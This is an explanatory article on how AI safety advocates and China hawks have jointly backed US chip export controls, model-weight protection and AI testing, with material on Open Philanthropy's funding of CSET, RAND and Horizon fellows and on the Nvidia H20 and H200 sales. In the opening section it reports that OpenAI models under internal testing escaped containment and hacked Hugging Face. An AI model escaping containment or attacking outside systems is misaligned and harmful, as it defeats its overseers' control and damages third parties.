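# Alliances between AI safety advocates and China hawks

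## Who the two camps are and what they want

Since about 2019, two groups in American politics with different worries about artificial intelligence (AI) have supported many of the same laws and rules. AI safety advocates are people and organisations that worry most about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it. China hawks are officials, legislators and analysts who see China as the main threat to the United States and want to restrict its technology and power. Both groups have backed limits on AI chip exports, checks on where exported chips end up, protection of AI models from theft, and government testing of the most capable models. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed as of 4 December.

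### The two camps

The safety advocates worry about AI no matter who builds it. A company may train a system whose abilities it cannot predict and whose behaviour it cannot reliably steer, and they argue that such a mistake becomes catastrophic once the system is capable enough. They gained a concrete example in 2026, when models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing internally broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded with a bill that would require AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut a model down and would let the federal government order a shutdown, as MacKenzie reports in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. A second bill would have the government monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their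 own, according to Rep. Whitesides's office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

The groups that lobby for such measures include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Network. Their allies in elected office are fairly new. The office of California state senator Scott Wiener credits a handful of state legislators, including Wiener and Alex Bores of New York, with the country's first AI safety laws, from 2025 on. Leicht writes in *The Devil You Know*, a commentary on AI politics, that the Republican Party has "no AI safety senators", so officials on the right can blame safety advocates without starting a fight inside the party. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports the launch of a bipartisan AI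 Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members, led by Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer.

The hawks are the older and more powerful camp. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, traces their movement to years of Chinese espionage, theft of trade secrets and pressure in the South China Sea, and says the first Trump presidency and then the pandemic strengthened it. House Republicans formed a China Task Force in May 2020, but AI was not yet its main technology concern, and its report that year spent most of its technology section on 5G networks. In January 2023 the House created its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which has since held regular hearings on AI. The hawks fear that a China with strong AI would expand surveillance at home and abroad, build better weapons and launch more cyber-attacks, though Kuntz complains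 that they rarely spell this out. Their case for restricting chip sales is clearer. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the Select Committee in April 2026 that selling China the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

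Other think tanks on this side are the Hudson Institute, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the America First Policy Institute. The leading hawks in Congress are Republicans: John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, Brian Mast, who chairs House Foreign Affairs, and Senators Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts. Many Democrats vote with them, but the right is divided. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) recounts a public fight in January 2026 between Mast and David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, over a bill to give Congress a say in chip exports. The hawks are therefore a separate group from the Trump administration and have often opposed it on chip sales.

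Some people belong to both camps. The best examples come from a Select Committee hearing on 25 June 2025, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* records that Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about AI that had escaped human control. He also announced a bill on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts. He wanted no such system released until it was safe, "whether it's American AI or Chinese AI" (quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*). His colleague Jill Tokuda asked whether any state, including the United States, might lose control of its own systems. The attendance list in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) also includes Moran, who became a chair of the safety caucus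 more than a year later.

The witnesses were just as mixed. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, speaks for the AI Policy Network. Jack Clark, representing Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that the United States can win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning will not be enough unless it gets safety right. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, says in CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* that her research covers both US-China competition and AI safety.

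### Why chips bring them together

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* names four properties that make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI:

- Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one data centre and draws a great deal of electricity.
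- A government can exclude people from it. A chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas an algorithm, once published, is available to everyone.
- Anyone can count it, in chips or in operations per second, so a rule can set a threshold and an inspector can check it.
- Few companies supply it. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, factories in Taiwan produce most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML makes machines without which no factory can produce the most advanced ones.

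Safety advocates see computing hardware as a rare means of controlling a technology that otherwise consists of ideas and code, while China hawks see an American lead worth defending. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* calls the gap in computing resources almost certainly the largest single US advantage over China in AI. It cites a Tencent executive who said in May 2025 that the shortage of chips and computing resources was his most severe problem.

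Rivals can copy AI models even if their access to chips is restricted. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. The shared agenda therefore covers finished models as well as hardware, and each camp has its own reason to support each measure.

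| Measure | AI safety reason | China hawk reason |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls: rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad | Fewer organisations can train dangerous models, which leaves more time to learn how to control them | China's armed forces and AI companies get less compute, and the American lead lasts longer |
| Chip security: technical or physical checks that an exported chip is in the country its licence names | Governments that know where large clusters are could later verify limits on training | Smuggling to China through third countries becomes harder |
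| Weight protection: defending AI laboratories against theft of their models | A thief can strip out a model's safeguards and run it with no oversight | Theft hands China the product of American research at almost no cost |
| Evaluation capacity: a government able to test frontier models | Testers can find dangerous abilities, or signs that a model evades control, before release | Security agencies learn what American and Chinese models can do in cyber-attacks and weapons work |

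The two camps' reasons for supporting export controls are compatible until the question of who should keep the chips comes up. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay for people who work on these policies, reconstructs the safety argument as the claim that the spread of powerful AI raises the risk of catastrophe, so export controls lower the risk by slowing the spread. This argument gives no reason for the United States to be the country that keeps the technology. The hawks add that premise, and many American researchers, according to the essay, assume it without noticing. Some in the safety camp reject even the safety argument. For example, alesziegler, a contributor to a forum for effective altruists, reported in *alesziegler's quick takes* finding the arguments against loosening the chip controls unconvincing.

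The security argument for testing AI models has become official policy. The government already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. In 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to them, according to the opening statement in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

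### Belief, tactics and coincidence

People who write about "the alliance" tend to run together three relationships that only look alike from outside.

A person may sincerely believe both that advanced AI could escape control and that Chinese dominance of it would be a disaster. Someone else may hold one of these beliefs and borrow the language of the other. Safety advocates have an obvious motive to borrow security framing, which presents a measure as protecting the nation against a foreign rival, because it gets a hearing from legislators who would ignore a talk about runaway machines. Two people may also simply support the same bill. In July 2026, Sen. Schiff's office (2026) published the endorsements for the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks. The endorsers include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the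 Future of Life Institute, the America First Policy Institute and Google. Such a list proves very little beyond a common interest in one bill.

Speeches are also weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Beall's testimony led Tokuda to call superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Yet *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, reports that Beall warned lawmakers at another meeting that the country could lose its competitive edge. He may believe both things, or he may believe only one and be adapting to his audience. Clark's two points raise the same difficulty, and his case is further complicated because his employer competes with Chinese developers.

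Better evidence comes from cases where the two causes favour different policies. A hawk with no interest in safety has reason to resist rules that bind only American laboratories, so Moran's sponsorship of a shutdown bill is better evidence of his beliefs than any vote to restrict Nvidia could be. The two causes also differ on rented computing power. Silicon Ranch suggests refusing to sell China chips while letting Chinese companies use them through cloud services, with monitoring for dangerous work. That would preserve most of the control a safety advocate wants, but a hawk would see it as a loophole. One of the three bills now attached to the defence bill contains provisions to close it.

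Private behaviour can also help show whether advocates are sincere, since one who uses security language as a tactic should sound different in internal memos, in grant applications or among foreign colleagues. Silicon Ranch relays an anecdote from the researcher Zilan Qian about American AI researchers who assumed that a Chinese colleague would want to help with work on export controls. Someone who saw the controls mainly as a weapon against China would not expect that. The anecdote suggests that at least some of the safety camp's support for the controls is sincerely about safety, and also rather naive. Joint drafting, shared staff and common funders would show that the two camps are allied in a stronger sense than voting the same way.

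### How an export rule is made, and why the defence bill matters

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the president. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods and technology, sets out which destinations require a licence, and maintains an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that face extra licence requirements.

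A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond in time is treated as having no objection (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). Disputes go first to a working committee, then to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

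The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes a standard of review into its rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) shows how much the wording can matter. An application almost always fails under a "presumption of denial" but may succeed under "case-by-case" review. Until January 2026 the presumption of denial covered the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and about five weeks later BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) moved the chip to case-by-case review. The rule took effect on publication, without a vote in Congress.

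Export controls imposed quickly can also be withdrawn quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models, but the next administration rescinded it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In 2026 the White House abruptly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then dropped them just as abruptly, according to CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm*.

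An act of Congress lasts longer, because a president cannot repeal it, but few bills pass. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, is attractive because it passes so reliably. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that Congress enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years through 2025, and that members of other committees attach their own bills to it partly for this reason. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of an NDAA. Each chamber writes its own version of the NDAA, and negotiators then agree on a common text, which both chambers must approve before the president signs it.

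Riders tend to fail in the negotiation over the final text. In 2025 the Senate passed a chip measure by Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, but negotiators dropped it after the White House objected. The three current bills have survived that stage. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. The bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, and require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories of them.

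### The main criticisms

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that chip controls, and the reasoning about compute behind them, feed a US-China AI race that nobody wins. Qian objects that calling export controls "AI safety" makes Chinese researchers and officials less willing to cooperate on safety. A third criticism is that the hawks, as the stronger partner, set the agenda while safety advocates lend it respectability. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) says longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, played a key part in bringing about the October 2022 chip controls. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) takes industry's side and warns that foreign customers will buy elsewhere, as they did after the 1998 defence bill put American satellites under weapons export rules.

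## The foundations and think tanks behind the security case for AI safety

Shared funders and staff are easier to document than private beliefs, and many of the documents here come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider advanced AI one of the gravest threats to human survival.

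### The grant that created CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank to advise the government on AI and national security. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the award a month later in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. On its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation argued that national security officials too often confuse technological superiority with security. A country can have the best technology and still suffer an accident with it, and a contest for the lead can turn into an arms race or tempt one side to strike first. Open Philanthropy took this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, and added that the "single-minded pursuit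 of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse. Its stated reasons suggest that it was funding advice that would make Washington more cautious about racing.

Open Philanthropy also said that advice on such a speculative subject might come too early to be useful, and that CSET might provoke premature regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. It said it would have to reconsider its support if the founding director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny went to the Biden White House in 2021, and in August of that year Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million.

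The founding staff had expertise from both camps. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy valued his unusual attentiveness to the risks of new technology. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at a CIA unit that studies public sources. Helen Toner had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who later worked in the White House, wrote about cybersecurity and relations between states.

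### Where later grants went

CSET's announcement puts the August 2021 increase slightly higher, at $42 million, and CSET says its funding from 2019 to 2025 totaled more than $100 million. Other donors contributed far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of RAND, a large research institute that has advised the Pentagon since the early Cold War. Open Philanthropy then made a series of gifts to RAND for him to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, publishes many of them on its site, including *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology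 Initiatives (2025)*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated use | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 over five years | Founding the centre | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| January 2022 | Technology policy fellows and their hosts | $2,869,940 | First group of fellows | Open Philanthropy |
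| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | RAND | $14,000,000 | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | RAND | $5,000,000 | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
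| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Several, including a new China research centre | Good Ventures |

The RAND gifts in the table total $46 million. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a third-party copy of the grants database, lists another $10 million in September 2025, which would need checking against the funder's own page. The 2025 gift is the clearest overlap of the two agendas in these records, since a foundation concerned with catastrophic AI risk helped pay for a centre on China. RAND also produced a report on protecting model weights.

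Open Philanthropy also funded smaller programmes at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, and, from June 2023, at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). It later ended its support for FAI with a final grant of $423,500 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety.

The fellowship programme put some people directly into government. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy names in the 2022 group, five went to Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the health department and the government's cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, including CSET. A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme. It trains people with technical knowledge and finds them one- or two-year placements, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.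 A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of such fellows while they work in Congress or a federal agency.

Horizon has since grown considerably. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment for donors, says every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. If so, the programme affects the government workforce long after the placements end.

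### From CSET's papers to the October 2022 chip controls

Critics' most specific claim is that this network produced the October 2022 export controls, which stopped Nvidia from selling China its best chip for training AI and restricted China's supply of chipmaking equipment. The case for CSET's influence has several steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

CSET's staff argued for chip controls before the government adopted them, as Jacobin documented in 2023. Carrick Flynn, who had come from an Oxford institute that studies existential risk, wrote a CSET paper in February 2020 supporting tighter export rules on semiconductors. That September, Matheny asked the House Budget Committee for controls on chipmaking equipment, imposed jointly with other countries. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body led by former Google chief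 Eric Schmidt, which recommended that the US stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. Saif Khan, who wrote repeatedly on chip supply chains at CSET, told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. He also recommended looking for ways to cooperate with China and avoid "races to the bottom".

The moves into government are equally well documented. Khan became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council in April 2021. Matheny held senior technology posts in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Kevin Wolf, who had run the export control system from 2010 to 2017, moved in the other direction, joining CSET as a senior fellow in February 2022. A year later, he praised the October controls before Congress.

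Accounts of what Khan and Matheny did about the rule while in office rest mostly on inference. Jacobin reasons that Matheny's job would have included advising on such controls, which is probably true but doesn't show what he advised. The Cairo Review says, without giving a source, that former CSET officials in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. A second Washington Examiner article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, repeats a description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of Biden's chip restrictions. But it says the Trump administration rescinded the rule in question. That can only be the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, so the article is weak evidence about the 2022 controls.

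The text of the October rule doesn't settle the matter either. It warns that China uses supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to analyse battlefield effects. Jacobin said this language could have come from a CSET paper. It could as easily have come from the Pentagon, and it concerns military power, which would worry a hawk with no interest in runaway AI. The rule also departed from Matheny's proposal for multilateral controls. The United States acted alone and brought in Japan and the Netherlands afterwards, against their wishes according to The Cairo Review. The fellowships are unlikely to have influenced the rule, because none of the 15 fellows in the 2022 group worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security or the National Security Council.

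In October 2023, when the Biden administration first tightened the controls, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. As chief executive, he had reasons to make his staff's work sound important, and "informed" can mean very little. Still, this is a participant's claim about a particular decision, and the evidence for 2022 includes nothing as direct.

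### Other causes of the controls

The Biden officials who made the policy had their own reasons for wanting to constrain China. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, says in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that he and a colleague argued all the time but agreed on the direction. They disagreed over whether the restrictions should be broad or leave industry more room. Sullivan had publicly listed computing technologies, including microelectronics and AI, as a national security priority that autumn. The Cairo Review, which is critical of CSET, traces the controls both to the AI safety case for governing compute and to the idea that the United States should exploit "choke points", meaning technologies that rivals need and only America or its allies supply. Members of Congress critical of China favoured exploiting choke points without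 any help from the AI safety movement.

The legal means also already existed. Farrell and Newman (2023), in *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China*, explain that the October rule binds manufacturers anywhere in the world that use specified American software or tools. The Trump administration had used the same technique against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2020. The word "stumbled" in the title implies that nobody needed to have designed the whole policy in advance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington Raises Stakes in War on Chinese Technology* compares the chip rules to an older precedent, the Cold War controls on machine tools. Those controls were officially about Soviet weapons, but Washington also used them to slow the whole Soviet economy.

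AI was still central to the 2022 decision. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told the journalist Alex Palmer that the government wanted to affect China's AI industry and that semiconductors were "the means to that end". CSET had been making this connection in print for more than two years. It therefore seems likely that its alumni helped decide what the controls covered, and perhaps how soon they came. But the administration was full of people who wanted to slow China, and it probably would have restricted advanced chips even without them.

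### The attacks and the replies

The network became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was hardly about China. The network's critics said that Open Philanthropy's fellows and grantees were turning Congress's attention from bias, misinformation and other harms of existing AI to speculative disasters. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that the licences for advanced AI that several people in the network supported would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser, who had handled the CSET grant, sat on Anthropic's board.

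The replies were partly convincing. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work that came with no equity, and that rules on the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND and CSET said that donors didn't control their conclusions. Horizon said that it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico had found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed "ideological diversity" and said that fellows need not share a particular worldview. The document suggests that the programme looked for sympathetic applicants, at least early on, but doesn't show that anyone told fellows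 what to do once they had a job.

Fortune (2023) retold the story as one of influence wielded "covertly", though the foundation publishes its grants and had named its first fellows with their host offices. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a better objection. He wanted full disclosure of where such staff came from, and thought that paying them through Horizon obscured their ties to the original donor. A legislator who meets a "Horizon fellow" may well not know who paid for the programme.

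The left-wing magazine Jacobin brought China into the dispute. Its 2023 article had been fairly careful about the October controls, allowing that they might not be the direct product of longtermist institutions. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in Jacobin in 2024 by the same writer, said the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Its evidence was the earlier article and the fact that CSET's members and alumni had advocated controls and then held posts from which they could shape them. Jacobin does identify a real tension, though. Whatever the movement's exact part in the decision, people worried about catastrophe had helped make the case for a policy that antagonised the other leading AI power.

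Republicans were at first more concerned with regulation at home. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI (summarised in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order*, 2023). In a letter to Matheny, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) then accused RAND of an "outsized role". RAND's spokesman said it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions.

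In late 2025 the Washington Examiner extended the accusation to export controls. It found that Horizon's own profiles credited one former fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with supporting export controls, and another, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, with research on how they could reduce risks from AI and biology. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. The article doesn't say that the fellow wrote the bill, and Banks's office didn't answer when the paper asked. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. A source close to the institute said fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls. Banks's record as a hawk is enough to explain why he sponsored the bill,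 without any donor influence. The fellow may have influenced the details, or had nothing to do with it.

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative student publication Stanford Review, Wang (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to that year's campaign to slow AI development. Wang traces the groups that helped organise an open letter by AI company employees back to effective altruist donors, and treats a leader's account on the movement's forum and a 2016 conference talk as further links. These links are good evidence that the people know one another but poor evidence of the "premeditated effort" Wang alleges, because people who share a worry will often have the same friends and funders, and will react to the same event without a plan.

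### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruists disagree about whether CSET calmed or inflamed the rivalry with China. Its defenders point to its early research, which found Chinese AI less advanced than many in Washington believed. They say staff under Matheny took on this work partly because exaggerated fears were making an arms race more likely. They also cite Toner's writing against alarm about China. This account fits the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for the founding grant.

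Other members of the movement give more weight to the export controls, which they consider a central case of hawkishness. They say the arguments they saw for the controls were about beating China. Some have also heard a rumour that senior people around Open Philanthropy were hawkish for years, though one person who repeated it gave it only even odds of being true.

One answer was that CSET's general work reduced tension, while the effect of its work on export controls was ambiguous. Some supporters liked the controls because they would set China back without directly speeding up American laboratories. Someone who fears advanced AI from any country can consistently want that and oppose a huge American programme to build it first. The critics reply that holding a rival back is also a way of seeking dominance.

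The distinction helps in judging motives but is a weaker defense of the results. The Chinese government had to respond to the controls themselves and had little reason to care whether their supporters also wanted American companies to go slower. C.J. Muse, a semiconductor analyst, told Palmer that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war. Farrell and Newman report that Xi Jinping blames the United States for a campaign to encircle and contain China. CSET's sober assessments of Chinese AI may have reduced alarm in Washington, but they could hardly do the same in Beijing once the controls were in force.

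The underlying disagreement is about which outcome is worse. Some effective altruists think an AI that obeyed the Chinese government would be about as bad as one that obeyed nobody. If they also think China has a good chance of getting there first, they may accept some extra risk of losing control to prevent it. Their opponents answer that China's leaders presumably want people to exist and live decent lives, which makes an uncontrolled AI far worse. Some also suspect that policy staff became hawkish in Washington, where it is a disadvantage to believe that AI will be enormously powerful but see no urgency about beating China. Others remember the argument for beating China as common throughout the movement until about ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If they are right, the policy staff may have kept an opinion that the rest of the movement later dropped.

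### What funding records can prove

Grant pages show who paid whom, how much and when, and what the funder said the money was for. The dates can also rule out some explanations, since a fellowship that began in 2022 cannot explain papers that CSET published in 2020. But a grant's stated purpose doesn't show how the recipient used the money, especially when a funder gives RAND's president millions to spend at his discretion. The amount also doesn't show whether a funder changed people's minds or chose people who already agreed with it. Matheny and Hannas had made their careers in intelligence before Open Philanthropy funded CSET.

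Some of the money is also hard to trace to its source. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. For 2024, however, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for other donors and give out the money under their own names. The filing describes the larger sum only as "HEALTH". Horizon says that its donors span the ideological spectrum, but that can't be checked from these entries.

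In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. Politico obtained the email, and RAND confirmed it. The email is better evidence than a grant because it shows what Alstott wanted and whom he said he had approached, though not whether any of them acted on it. No comparable document has surfaced for the October 2022 export controls. Researchers would usually look in the public comments that companies and experts file on a proposed rule. According to Wolf's testimony to Congress, which Jacobin quotes, the Bureau of Industry and Security chose a legal basis that let it publish the controls without asking for comments first.

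## The fight over Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales to China

The October 2022 controls allowed Nvidia to design weaker chips for China. When Washington tightened the limits, Nvidia designed weaker chips again, ending with the H20. In 2025 and 2026, China hawks and safety advocates opposed sales of the H20 and then of the much stronger H200, which put them at odds with both Nvidia and the White House.

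### A chip designed around the rules

Export rules rate an AI chip mainly by its processing power. The official measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 2,400. The H100 and H200 each perform 1,979 trillion, for a score of about 15,800.

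Nvidia cut the H20's memory speed far less than its processing power. Training a model is mostly arithmetic, so a chip with little processing power trains slowly. During inference, which means running a finished model, the chip first processes the user's text, which is also mostly arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory. The processor often has to wait for them at this stage, so faster memory helps more than a faster processor. The H20 therefore beats the H100 at inference, as a note in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out. Washington had nevertheless banned the H100 from China and allowed the H20.

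Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. That was fair for training but misleading for inference, which was becoming more important. By 2025, AI companies were getting better results by letting models reason longer before answering and by running them as agents on long tasks, both of which use a lot of computing power after training.

### The H20 licences and the 15% share

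In mid-April 2025 the government told Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD that they needed licences to sell such chips to China, according to company filings described in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* reports that Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next.

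Three months later the administration reversed itself. Nvidia announced on 14 July that officials had promised to grant the licences. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, connects the change to a trade truce in which Washington lifted several export controls and China released more rare-earth minerals. Trump's team had insisted throughout the talks that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now described it as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Trading the H20 control for minerals made it hard to defend as purely a security measure.

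In August the White House asked for 15% of the revenue from the sales. By the end of the month it had not written rules for collecting the money, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could not restart sales without them (Duffy, 2025, *Nvidia says it’s missing out on China sales as it awaits guidelines*).

The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips over security concerns, and that about 700,000 H20s sat idle. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, says instead that Beijing wanted local companies to buy from Huawei. The Institute for Progress also considered the possibility that Beijing was refusing the H20 to get a better American chip.

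### The H200 decision

The better chip then under discussion was the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newest design, Blackwell, with half the performance of the flagship B300 at about half the price. Trump had said in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip made 30% to 50% less powerful, but in November his administration decided against it. On 8 December he allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and said the government would take 25% of the sales revenue.

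The law made that share hard to collect. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge fees for licence applications, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains, and other laws bar taxes on exports. So the administration taxed the chips as imports. Nvidia would bring them from the factory in Taiwan to the United States for inspection, pay a 25% duty there and send them on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The White House imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026, and it covers the same range of chips as the new licensing rule, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes.

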